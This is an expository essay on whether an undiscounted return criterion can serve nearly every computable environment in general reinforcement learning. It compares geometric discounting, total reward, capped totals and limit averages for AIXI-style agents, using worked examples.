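# Undiscounted Return in General Reinforcement Learning: Can One Criterion Serve Nearly Every Computable Environment?

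## The question and the setting in which it arises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn from reward. The agent acts, its surroundings respond with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to make the rewards high. Adding up the rewards works for a game that ends, but in an endless interaction the sum may be infinite for good and bad behaviour alike, so comparing them requires another rule. The usual rule, discounting, counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, left open whether any rule without discounting can work in nearly every environment.

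### Agents, environments and AIXI

At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. This range loses no generality, since any bounded rewards can be rescaled to fit it. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine a probability distribution over runs, and therefore over infinite sequences of rewards, which are called reward streams.

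An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. This broad class includes every game with written rules, every simulator anyone has built, and oddities such as an environment that gives reward only when the agent repeats the action it took exactly a thousand steps earlier.

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning concerns a much narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes (MDPs). Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe the standard version, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and reward that depend only on the current state and action. Any environment can be treated as an MDP by calling the whole history the state, but then no state ever recurs, and the theorems about finite MDPs rely heavily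 on states recurring. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, argues for considering the wider class because an agent in the real world does not see everything and some changes, such as losing an arm, are permanent.

A criterion is a rule for ranking policies by the reward streams they produce. If the criterion assigns a number to each stream, that number is the return, and a policy's value in an environment is its expected return there. Majeed defines return and value from any step onwards, so a policy's future performance can be evaluated after any history. The optimal value is the least upper bound of the values of all policies.

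The choice of criterion matters most for AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that Hutter (2003) describes at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis (strictly, with a slightly larger class, in which a program need only approximate the probabilities from below). It gives each one a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand, so simple environments count for most. The weighted sum of these environments behaves as a single environment, called the mixture, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in it. As the history grows, hypotheses that predicted it badly lose weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves as a precise definition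 of what an agent with unlimited computing power ought to do.

What an agent ought to do depends on the measure used to judge it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximizing expected cumulative reward, averaged over all computable environments. The formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) makes "cumulative" more explicit by including a lifetime for the agent and a discount factor. The theory of induction behind AIXI supplies the weights on environments, but not the lifetime or the discount factor.

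### What discounting buys and what it costs

Geometric discounting, the standard kind, multiplies each reward by a factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The return of the stream r₁, r₂, r₃, … is

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where the factor in front makes a stream of nothing but ones come out at exactly 1. The sum converges for every stream of bounded rewards, which is the main attraction.

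Sometimes the discount reflects a real feature of the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of money that earns interest and an agent that may stop working at any moment for reasons outside its control. If the agent has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at every step, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards until it stops equals the discounted sum over an infinite run. A factor of 0.95 would suit a robot with a one in twenty chance of breaking down at each step. When the problem has no such feature, γ is artificial and someone has to choose it.

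Choosing the discount factor γ sets the agent's time scale. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry half of the remaining discount weight. For geometric discounting, Hutter gives it as ln(1/2)/ln γ, which is about 14 steps at γ = 0.95. He says such an agent cannot or will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

A small environment shows how discounting can go wrong. The agent makes one choice at the start. "Left" gives a reward of 1 for each of the next N steps and 0 for ever after, while "right" gives 0 for N steps and 1 for ever after. Anyone without a special reason to hurry would go right. The discounted return is 1 − γᴺ for left and γᴺ for right, so the agent goes right only while γᴺ is above one half. With γ = 0.95 it chooses correctly for N = 13 but wrongly for N = 14, and at N = 20 left has a return of 0.64 against 0.36 for right. Raising γ to 0.99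 delays the first wrong choice to N = 69. No γ below 1 removes the problem, since N can be any whole number and each N gives a computable environment. Hutter makes the general point with board games, where a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one.

Setting γ very close to 1 also causes practical problems. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that tasks without natural end points need such factors for the agent to give weight to long-run behaviour, but that learning algorithms then converge slowly and may become unstable. Another option is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age, which avoids fixing one global number in advance.

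### Majeed's question and where it comes from

In a few pages on how to give a general agent a goal, Majeed lets the return be almost any function of the infinite history but requires it to be "admissible", meaning that at every step the supremum over all policies of the expected return is finite. This rules out any policy with an infinite expected return, as well as any sequence of policies whose expected returns grow without bound. Bounded rewards do not guarantee admissibility, since the undiscounted sum of the rewards 1, 1, 1, … is infinite. Discounted returns are admissible whatever the rewards.

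Majeed names the limit average, the value that the running average of the rewards approaches, as one of the most popular undiscounted returns. This limit may not exist unless the environment has some connecting structure. Replacing it with the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the running average keeps coming back, makes the return admissible in every environment. Majeed calls this a "cheap trick" in a footnote. He suspects that it would extend the undiscounted approach to somewhat more environments, but doubts that it orders policies meaningfully, and he leaves the search for the right class of environments to others. He concludes that it is not apparent whether there exists "any undiscounted notion which can cover almost every domain of interest".

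For that sentence Majeed cites Mahadevan (1996), *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, which addresses a narrower question. The paper surveys algorithms that maximize average reward, recommends the average as an undiscounted framework for cyclical tasks, and tests one of the algorithms, R-learning, in a grid world and on a simulated robot. The results suggest that, with tuning, R-learning can outperform Q-learning, the best-studied discounted method. Mahadevan reports that several of the algorithms provably find a policy with the highest average reward, but none reliably picks out, among all such policies, the ones that also collect the most reward on the way to a goal. This is decent evidence that the average leaves something out even in the problems these methods were designed for. It is not a result about computable environments in general, and the step from this difficulty to the suggestion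 that perhaps nothing covers almost every domain looks like Majeed's own.

The universal version of the worry is older than the thesis and comes from Majeed's supervisor, Hutter. In his 2003 paper on AIXI, Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model and tries to remove it. If people know the agent's lifetime, they can add up rewards until it ends. Usually they do not know it, because how long anyone is willing to run a system depends on how well it does. Discounting later rewards does not help, since "every damping introduces a time scale", and letting γ approach 1 brings back the problems of an infinite horizon. Hutter does define an infinite horizon without any free parameter, but in certain environments it produces agents that put off their reward forever.

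Hutter was left undecided whether any large and simple number would do for the horizon (his example is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps) or whether the choice would turn out to be a central topic for planning in any AI system. Six years later, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) still had no proof that AIXI is essentially independent of its parameters, including the horizon. He expected that it is, and ranked the problem last in importance on his list. Majeed's remarks suggest that it deserved a higher place, because the theory of general agents is meant to provide a goal for "all domains of interest".

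Current work still tends to address either history-dependent environments or undiscounted return, but not both. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets observations and rewards depend on the entire past but discounts its infinite-horizon return. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the discount factor but assumes a weakly communicating MDP, roughly one where the agent can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other such state.

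### Five tests for a criterion

Admissibility is a low bar. A return that gave every reward stream the number zero would clear it. A criterion worth having should also pass these tests:

- It covers every reward stream that can arise.
- It ranks a policy above another that is plainly worse.
- Some policy attains the optimum, or nearly attains it.
- Plans stay consistent over time, so that an agent which follows the best plan has no reason to drop it later merely because time has passed.
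- An agent that does not know its environment can pursue it.

Coverage fails in two ways. The plain sum can be infinite, which admissibility rules out. The running average stays between 0 and 1 but may never converge, and then there is no return whose expectation one could check.

One policy is "plainly worse" than another, in the sense needed here, if it never collects more reward at any step, whatever happens, and collects strictly less at some step that is sure to come. A criterion should rank it lower, but the limit average can fail to do so. Hutter observes that an agent can behave arbitrarily for the first k steps, even if k is a billion, and optimally afterwards without changing its limit average.

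An example in Hutter's 2006 paper applies to both the attainment and consistency tests. The agent has two actions, "wait" and "take", and its only reward comes the first time it takes. If that happens at step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k, so 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, and so on towards 1. Under the plain sum, taking one step later always gives a higher return, but always waiting gives nothing, so no policy attains the supremum of 1.

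Many policies come close to the optimum. For example, taking at step 100 gives a return of 0.99. Under any criterion with a finite optimal value, near-optimal policies exist by the definition of a supremum. The weaker half of the attainment test therefore adds a requirement only if a single policy must stay close to the optimum after every history, as in Majeed's definition of a nearly optimal policy.

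Suppose the same agent instead maximizes reward over a moving window that covers the current step and the next. At every step, waiting once and then taking beats taking at once, so the agent always plans to take at the next step and never does. Each plan is the best one by the agent's own criterion when it is made, but the agent abandons it one step later. A geometric discounter does not have this problem. With γ = 0.95, it calculates at the start that step 5 is the best time to take, and it follows that plan. It receives a reward of 0.8 and gives up the last fifth of what was on offer.

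The remaining test is whether the agent learns. By Hutter's standard, it should eventually perform as well as an agent that knew the environment from the beginning. Geometric discounting fails this test even in very simple environments such as a bandit, a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. For every γ below 1, the agent that maximizes expected discounted reward given its beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior machine, because trying another would lower its expected reward now and it discounts the possible later gain too heavily to make up the difference. Not every such failure is due to the criterion, since an environment may contain traps, situations from which the best long-run value can never again be reached, and no learner can avoid a trap that it has no way of recognizing.

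Geometric discounting does fairly well on these tests. It assigns a value to every reward stream, every extra reward increases that value, an optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many actions and observations, and its plans are consistent. Its defects are that it falls short on learning and depends on an arbitrary time scale. An undiscounted criterion is meant to remove the time scale, but it has to do so without losing too many of the advantages of discounting.

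### What "almost every" could mean

Majeed does not define "almost every", and much depends on its meaning. The strictest reading is every computable environment. A mathematician might take it to mean all but a set of probability zero under AIXI's prior weights. The loosest reading is a broad, natural class that excludes only unimportant environments.

Under this prior, "all but a set of zero probability" means "all". Every computable environment has a program, and programs are finite strings, so one can list all the environments. The prior gives each of them the weight 2⁻ᴷ, which is tiny for a complicated environment but never zero, so a set with zero total weight must be empty. When the possibilities form a continuum, a set can have zero probability without being empty. If one draws the odds of a slot machine uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, for example, any particular value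 has probability zero, and one can exclude a few awkward values without losing any probability.

Allowing exceptions of small weight, say a thousandth of the total, would be too lenient. The weights have a finite sum, so some finite list of environments carries all but a thousandth of it, and a criterion that worked only on that list would qualify. The list would also depend on the programming language used to measure program length.

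For AIXI, even one exception matters, however complicated or far-fetched the environment in which it occurs. Suppose that in one computable environment, some policy has a positive probability of producing reward streams to which the criterion assigns no return. The mixture gives that environment positive weight, so the policy also has a positive probability of producing those streams in the mixture. Its expected return in the mixture, which AIXI is supposed to maximize, is then undefined.

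The remaining reading concerns a broad natural class of environments, and most positive theorems fall under it. They state a condition, such as weak communication, and prove that a criterion behaves well wherever that condition holds. This is probably the only reading under which the answer to Majeed's question could be an unqualified yes. However, Hutter noted in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that a particular choice of horizon may work for special classes of environment, but the universal mixture does not belong to any of them. A theorem might therefore show that a criterion succeeds in every environment an agent is at all likely to meet, and still not apply to the mixture, in which AIXI plans.

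## Adding up all the rewards

The simplest undiscounted return is total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. If no reward is negative, the running total never falls, so it either approaches a finite limit or grows without bound, in which case the return is infinite. In the earlier choice between "left" and "right", left gives a total of N and right gives infinity, so total reward is higher for right, the correct choice, for every N. No geometrically discounted return gives the correct choice for every N.

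Total reward cannot rank two policies whose rewards both add up to infinity, even when one is plainly worse. The reward streams 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both have an infinite total, although the first is ahead by 50 after 100 steps and by 500 after 1,000. If every policy in an environment earns at least 0.01 a step, they are all optimal by this criterion.

With negative rewards, the running total may not have a limit. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment that gives a reward of (−1)ᵗ at step t whatever the agent does. The running total alternates between −1 and 0, so total reward is undefined for every agent. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 turns them into 0, 1, 0, 1, …, whose total is infinite.

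A standard fix is to add up the positive and negative rewards separately and require both expected sums to be finite. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, assume this for every policy in a finite MDP. They prove that a policy's expected reward must then be zero in every recurrent state, meaning a state to which the process is certain to return. The process visits such a state infinitely often, so a nonzero expected reward there would make one of the two sums infinite. In a finite MDP, the assumption therefore holds only if expected rewards tend to zero over time.

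### Environments that come to an end

The obvious case is an absorbing environment, which has a final state that it never leaves and that gives no reward. Suppose that at each step of a game, safe play gives a reward of 0.5 and then ends the game with probability 0.1, while greedy play gives 1 and ends it with probability 0.25. The game lasts 10 steps on average under safe play and 4 under greedy play, so the expected totals are 5 and 4. Mixing the two does not help, because one greedy step followed by safe play has an expected total of 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.75.

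Other criteria do worse here. The limit average is 0 for both policies, since the game is sure to end. Geometric discounting with γ = 0.95 ranks greedy play slightly higher, with a return of 0.174 against 0.172.

Problems of this kind are known as stochastic shortest path problems. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give conditions under which total reward works about as well as discounting. They state them in costs, which are negative rewards. There are finitely many states, one of them final and free of reward. A stationary policy, one that chooses its action from the current state alone, is "proper" if it reaches the final state with probability 1 from every starting state. At least one proper policy must exist, and every improper stationary policy must have a total of minus infinity from some starting state. (If there are infinitely many actions,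 some continuity conditions are needed as well.)

Under these conditions, some proper stationary policy is optimal. The optimal values are also the only solution of Bellman's equation, which sets the value of each state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. Any initial guess converges to the optimal values when repeatedly updated with this equation.

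In their smallest example, the agent can stay where it is at a reward of −1 per step, or leave for the final state at a reward of −2. Leaving at once gives −2, leaving after k steps gives −(k + 2), and staying forever gives minus infinity. The update replaces a guess v with the larger of v − 1 and −2. A first guess of 10 takes 12 updates to reach the correct value of −2, because each update reduces the error by 1. Under discounting, each update would reduce the error by at least a fixed proportion.

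The same example shows that rescaling rewards, which is harmless under discounting, can stop total reward from distinguishing between policies. If −2 becomes 0, −1 becomes 1/2 and 0 becomes 1, then leaving yields 0, 1, 1, 1, … and staying yields 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …. Both totals are infinite, so total reward no longer favours leaving. Adding a positive constant to every reward favours policies that take longer to finish, because they receive the constant at every extra step.

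Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's results also depend on never finishing being infinitely bad. They point out that the results fail for problems in which waiting is free and only stopping has a payoff. In a simple example from Lee and Ryu, an agent can stay in a state for no reward or move on for a reward of 1. Both actions have an optimal value of 1, since an agent that stays can still collect the reward later. An agent that always chooses an action with the highest value may therefore stay forever and get nothing.

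In another state of their example, staying gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives −1. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step will eventually leave, so its value is −1, while an agent that never leaves has a value of 0. The value therefore jumps from −1 to 0 when the probability of leaving goes from arbitrarily small to zero. Lee and Ryu avoid the jump by searching only among policies that give every action some probability, and they prove that certain learning algorithms converge within that set. They study undiscounted rewards because much recent training of large language models by reinforcement learning uses no discounting. In that training, the only reward comes at the end of the trajectory, which keeps the total finite.

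The wider class of history-dependent environments needs a stronger condition than certain termination. When there are infinitely many states, *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) calls a policy proper if the expected number of steps to termination is finite. Certain termination does not guarantee this. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 per step and end at step n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1, so the environment ends with probability 1. But the expected number of steps is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite, and so is the expected total reward. If rewards are bounded and a single finite number limits the expected duration under every policy, total reward is admissible in Majeed's sense.

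This class includes discounted problems rewritten without an explicit discount. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) relies on the fact that every discounted MDP can be converted into one that is sure to end. The conversion uses the stopping chance described in the introduction to move γ from the return into the environment.

### Capping the total

Legg and Hutter (2007) do something similar in *Universal Intelligence* to measure an agent's performance across all computable environments without choosing a discount factor. They compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per step with one that averages 0.2 for 80 steps while exploring and then gets 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

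They observe that discounting keeps the sum finite and determines how much a later reward is worth. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The return is then the plain sum, with no discount function, and they regard the time preference as already factored into the rewards.

Within this class, total reward passes the first two tests from the introduction, because every stream has a finite return and any extra reward increases it. It fails the attainment test. The earlier "wait or take" environment stays within the cap, since it gives only one reward and that reward is always less than 1, but no policy in it is optimal.

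The cap also excludes many environments. A reward of 0.01 or more can arrive at most 100 times, so an endless series of chess games with the same reward for each win is not in the class. To include it, someone has to make the rewards shrink. If the kth win earns 2⁻ᵏ, all the wins after the tenth together make up about 0.1% of the total possible reward. If it earns 1/(k(k + 1)), they make up about 9%. Both versions satisfy the cap, and choosing between them means choosing a discount function.

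No single discounting scheme solves the problem of left and right either. If the multipliers have a finite sum, then for some N the first N steps account for more than half of it, and for that N the agent should go left. One could choose a different scheme for each N, but then the class contains versions of the environment that favour left and versions that favour right, and their prior weights determine how much each version counts. This is arguably less arbitrary than picking γ = 0.95, but the weights, and therefore the time preference, depend on the choice of programming language.

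Legg and Hutter anticipate the objection that a cap is unrealistic if the environment is the whole universe. They reply that reward comes from a goal system that interprets the state of the universe, and that such a system could keep rewards within the cap. They suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to enforce it. This answers the objection but brings back the discount function.

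The cap was also awkward in practice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that runs agents in randomly generated programs, and noted that there is no way of knowing whether a program will stay within the cap. This follows from the halting problem. Suppose a program gives no reward while it runs some other computation, then gives a reward of 1 twice if that computation finishes. The program stays within the cap exactly when the computation never finishes, and no general method can decide whether a computation will finish.

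One could enforce the cap instead of checking it, by keeping a running total and cancelling any reward that would take it above 1. This leaves every environment in the class unchanged, so the definition is still usable even though membership in the class is undecidable. But it badly distorts environments outside the class. The stream 1, 1, 1, … becomes 1, 0, 0, …, so nothing the agent does after the first step matters. Legg and Veness rejected geometric discounting for their test because it gives the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has learned the most. They used undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length, so their time scale is the length of a trial.

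Later work extends the cap to negative rewards. Alexander and colleagues admit a computable environment (with rational probabilities) only if every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions a stricter option, limiting the size of the nth reward to 2⁻ⁿ. This is easy to enforce, but it caps the reward at step 10 at about 0.001, so it amounts to very steep discounting.

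### Unbounded totals under a universal prior

A universal agent averages over environments, and this creates a difficulty even if the return is finite in each of them. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves a theorem about it for utility functions, which assign a number to a whole infinite sequence of perceptions. It has four main premises:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment. The environments are deterministic here, so each is a program that turns the agent's actions into perceptions.
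- Some computable function gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each such environment, given its program. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility is "computably unbounded" from above. A program can inspect a finite beginning of a sequence and guarantee a minimum utility however the sequence continues, and these guaranteed minimums have no upper limit, even among sequences that agree with what the agent has already seen.

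Every policy's expected utility is therefore either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is undefined for every policy.

The proof relies on the fact that short programs can output enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each program that outputs a number, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies perceptions whose utility is at least that number. These environments ignore the agent's actions, so the construction works for every policy. Their probabilities have a computable lower bound, while the utilities grow as fast as B. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many terms, so the sum cannot converge.

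De Blanc thinks the most philosophically questionable premise is that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like assuming that people care about their perception of their family and not about the family. This is a fair doubt about utility functions in general, but it matters little here because reward is one of the agent's perceptions. For a reward criterion, the premise most open to doubt is that utility is unbounded. De Blanc considers dropping that premise perhaps the simplest solution, since expected utility then always converges. Shrinking the set of hypotheses would also work, but the agent would lose its intended generality.

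Under a universal prior, we cannot make extreme outcomes unlikely enough to keep an unbounded computable utility, an approach suggested by a commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. De Blanc (2007) had already shown in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, in a simpler setting where the environment is a function from numbers to numbers, a computable utility has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

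Total reward has no upper limit even if each reward is at most 1. The 2009 theorem assumes that every sequence has a finite utility, so it does not apply directly to total reward, which fails for a simpler reason. One computable environment gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does. Even if its weight in AIXI's mixture is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it makes the expected total of every policy infinite. Experience does not help, because after any history some computable environment fits everything so far and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If rewards of −1 are also possible, another environment contributes minus infinity, and the expected total is undefined.

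Even if we exclude environments with an infinite total, the expected total is still infinite for every policy. For each whole number k, consider an environment that gives a reward of 1 on each of the first 2ᵏ steps and nothing afterwards. Specifying k takes about 2 log₂ k bits, so the environment's weight is at least c/k² for some positive constant c. Its contribution to the expected total is at least 2ᵏc/k², which grows without limit as k increases. A single cap on every environment's total, such as Legg and Hutter's, prevents this because the weights have a finite sum and no environment can contribute more than its weight.

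## The long-run average, and reward streams that have none

Dividing the running total by the number of steps keeps it from growing without bound. The running average after m steps is (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m, and the limit average is its limit as m increases, if there is one. The streams 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both have infinite totals, but their limit averages are 1 and 1/2. In the choice between "left" and "right", "right" has a limit average of 1 and "left" has 0, whatever N is.

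Some streams have no limit average. Hutter gives the example of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before:

| Steps so far | Total reward | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 5 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 31 | 21 | 21/31 ≈ 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 1/3 |
| 127 | 85 | 85/127 ≈ 0.669 |

The running average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s and a little above 2/3 at the end of every run of 1s, so it swings between the two forever. Each run is one step longer than everything before it, so even a very late run is long enough to move the average. If the runs instead last 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps, each run's share of the history shrinks toward zero, and the average converges to 1/2. A lemma of Hutter's implies that if each run is b times as long as the previous one, the running average swings between 1/(b + 1)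 and b/(b + 1). For b = 10, that is between about 0.09 and 0.91.

A one-line program can compute the doubling-run stream, because the reward at step t is 1 exactly when t has an odd number of binary digits. An environment that produces this stream whatever the agent does therefore has a short program, which gives it a fairly large weight in AIXI's mixture. As a result, no policy has a limit-average value in the mixture and, as with total reward, experience does not help.

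An agent can also create such a stream in an ordinary MDP. If a single state has two buttons, giving rewards of 1 and 0, an agent that alternates between them in runs that each last twice as long as the one before has no limit average. The standard theory avoids this by considering only stationary policies. Dewanto and Gallagher note that in a finite MDP the expected average converges for every stationary policy.

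Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, allow every policy but restrict the environments. They call an environment explorable if some policy has a limit average at least as high as the highest level that any other policy's running average keeps returning to. The two-button environment is explorable, since always pressing the better button gives a limit average of 1. The environment that gives rewards in doubling runs is not, even though the agent's actions there don't affect the rewards.

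Weighting the rewards differently gives some of these streams a long-run average, but not all. If the reward at step t has weight 1/t, all the runs in the doubling-run stream end up with nearly equal weight, and its weighted average approaches 1/2. But for any fixed positive weights with an infinite sum, there is some stream whose weighted average has no limit. Such a stream gives rewards of 1 until the weighted average is above 0.9, then rewards of 0 until it is below 0.1, and keeps alternating. Each switch must happen because the remaining weights always have an infinite sum. The stream is computable if the weights are. Weights with a finite sum avoid this problem, but using them is discounting.

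### Lower and upper averages

The usual fix is to replace the limit of the running average with its limit inferior, called the lower average, or its limit superior, called the upper average. Both exist for every bounded stream. For the doubling-run stream, they are 1/3 and 2/3. When they are equal, their common value is the limit average.

For any number below the lower average, the running average eventually stays above that number. The running average also keeps coming close to the upper average, but the upper average doesn't limit how far it falls in between or for how long. Ryabko and Hutter describe maximizing the upper average as a more moderate goal, in which the agent only has to get as close as desired to the best possible average infinitely often.

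These two criteria can rank two streams in opposite orders. A steady reward of 0.4 per step has a larger lower average than the doubling-run stream (0.4 against 1/3) but a smaller upper average (0.4 against 2/3). Which stream has the larger total reward depends on the number of steps. After 63 steps the steady stream is ahead, 25.2 to 21, but after 127 it is behind, 50.8 to 85.

 

Majeed doubts the lower average, which he calls a "cheap trick", and simple arithmetic supports him. The doubling-run stream and a steady stream of 1/3 per step both have a lower average of 1/3. Yet the doubling-run stream is never behind, it is ahead by more than 42 after 127 steps, and its lead has no upper limit. The upper average has the opposite fault. It is the same for the doubling-run stream and a steady 2/3 per step, although the steady stream is never more than a third of a point behind and is ahead by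 21 after 63 steps.

The problem is worse if the runs lengthen faster. Let the kth run last k! steps (1, 2, 6, 24, 120, …), again alternating between 1s and 0s. The running average is 0.83 after 153 steps and 0.15 after 873, and later swings come ever closer to 1 and 0. The lower average is therefore 0, the same as for a stream with no reward, so it ranks a policy that earns this stream equal to one that never earns anything, though the first is plainly better. Some losses also leave the limit average unchanged, but only those that become negligible as a share of the time elapsed, whereas the loss here repeatedly grows to make up nearly the whole history.

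### Expectation before or after the limit

Chance adds a further difficulty. Suppose a fair coin decides at the start whether the agent gets the doubling-run stream or its mirror image, in which every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1. The mirror stream also has a lower average of 1/3 and an upper average of 2/3, so the lower average is 1/3 whichever way the coin lands. Yet the expected reward at every step is 1/2, because one stream gives 1 and the other gives 0.

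Majeed calculates the return of each run and then takes the expectation, which gives the coin flip a value of 1/3. The standard definition for MDPs, as Dewanto and Gallagher state it, takes the limit of the expected average over the first m steps as m grows. With a lower limit instead, this gives 1/2. For bounded rewards, both orders give the same value if almost every run has a limit average. Otherwise, taking the expectation last can only lower the value under the lower average and can only raise it under the upper average.

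The order affects decisions. An agent choosing between the coin flip and a steady reward of 0.4 picks the coin flip if it takes the expectation first, and the steady reward if it takes the expectation last. A company with thousands of agents, each with its own coin, should prefer the coin flip because it would collect close to 1/2 per agent at every step. Someone with a single agent whose running average must stay above 0.35 should prefer the steady reward.

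For an agent like AIXI, a strong reason to take the expectation last is that otherwise the value of a mixture can differ from the weighted average of the values of its parts. The coin flip, for example, is a mixture of two environments with equal weights. Each has a value of 1/3 under the lower average, but their mixture has a value of 1/2 if the expectation comes first.

This leads to inconsistent plans. Suppose the agent can leave the coin flip at any time for a steady reward of 0.4. At the start, staying forever is worth 1/2, so the agent plans to stay. The first reward shows which stream it has, since the doubling-run stream starts with 1 and the mirror stream with 0. Either way, staying is now worth 1/3, so the agent leaves. It could have predicted from the start that it would abandon its plan after one step.

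Majeed's order avoids the problem. The return is a fixed function of the whole run, so its expectation before an observation equals the probability-weighted average of its expectations afterwards. The drawback is that the agent gives no credit for swings that cancel out across runs, which the company with thousands of agents would exploit.

### Averages over time and averages over runs

In the coin-flip example, the time average differs from the ensemble average. A time average follows one run over many steps, while an ensemble average looks at one step across many possible runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if, with probability 1, the time average equals the ensemble average at every step. (Other work uses "ergodic" for environments in which the agent can always revisit states.) They also define a weaker,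 asymptotic version, in which the ensemble average only has to approach the time average eventually. They prove that the weaker version holds in a finite Markov chain with a single recurrent class, a set of states that the process ends up in and keeps revisiting, provided that the chain does not go round in a fixed cycle.

The coin flip fails both definitions because its ensemble average is always 1/2 and its time average does not exist. But failing them is not always a problem. The fixed stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … also fails because its ensemble average alternates between 0 and 1, yet its limit average is 1/2 on any reading.

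Baumann and colleagues' main example is a betting game. The agent starts with 100 and stakes some fraction of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. It wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails, and its reward is the change in its wealth. If it stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical run has about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one is above 100. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150 and median wealth is about 0.52.

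Smaller stakes do better in a typical run. The best stake is a quarter of current wealth. One head and one tail then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, or about 0.6% growth a round. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, still lost money in this game. Agents trained with three modified methods learned to win. One method rewards changes in a transformed version of wealth, another includes an estimate of long-run growth in the objective, and the third trains the agent on many successive rounds at once.

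They argue that average-reward reinforcement learning would not help, because it still takes an expected value first and so favours staking everything. This is correct for the standard order, but not for Majeed's, which averages within each run first. The rewards in a run add up to the total change in wealth. If the agent always stakes everything, that total approaches −100 in almost every run, and the average reward approaches 0. If it always stakes some fixed fraction below one half, its wealth grows exponentially in almost every run and the average is infinite. Averaging within each run rules out staking everything, but it does not rank a quarter against a tenth, because both give an infinite average.

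The conflict between the two averages in this game depends on unbounded rewards. A tiny and shrinking share of runs accounts for nearly all the expected wealth, which is possible only because wealth has no upper limit. Suppose the reward at each step were w/(w + 100), where w is the agent's current wealth. This reward starts at 1/2 and stays below 1. If the agent stakes everything, the reward approaches 0 in almost every run, and so does the expected reward. If it stakes a quarter, both approach 1. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 therefore removes the reason to distrust expected values in this game.

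Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

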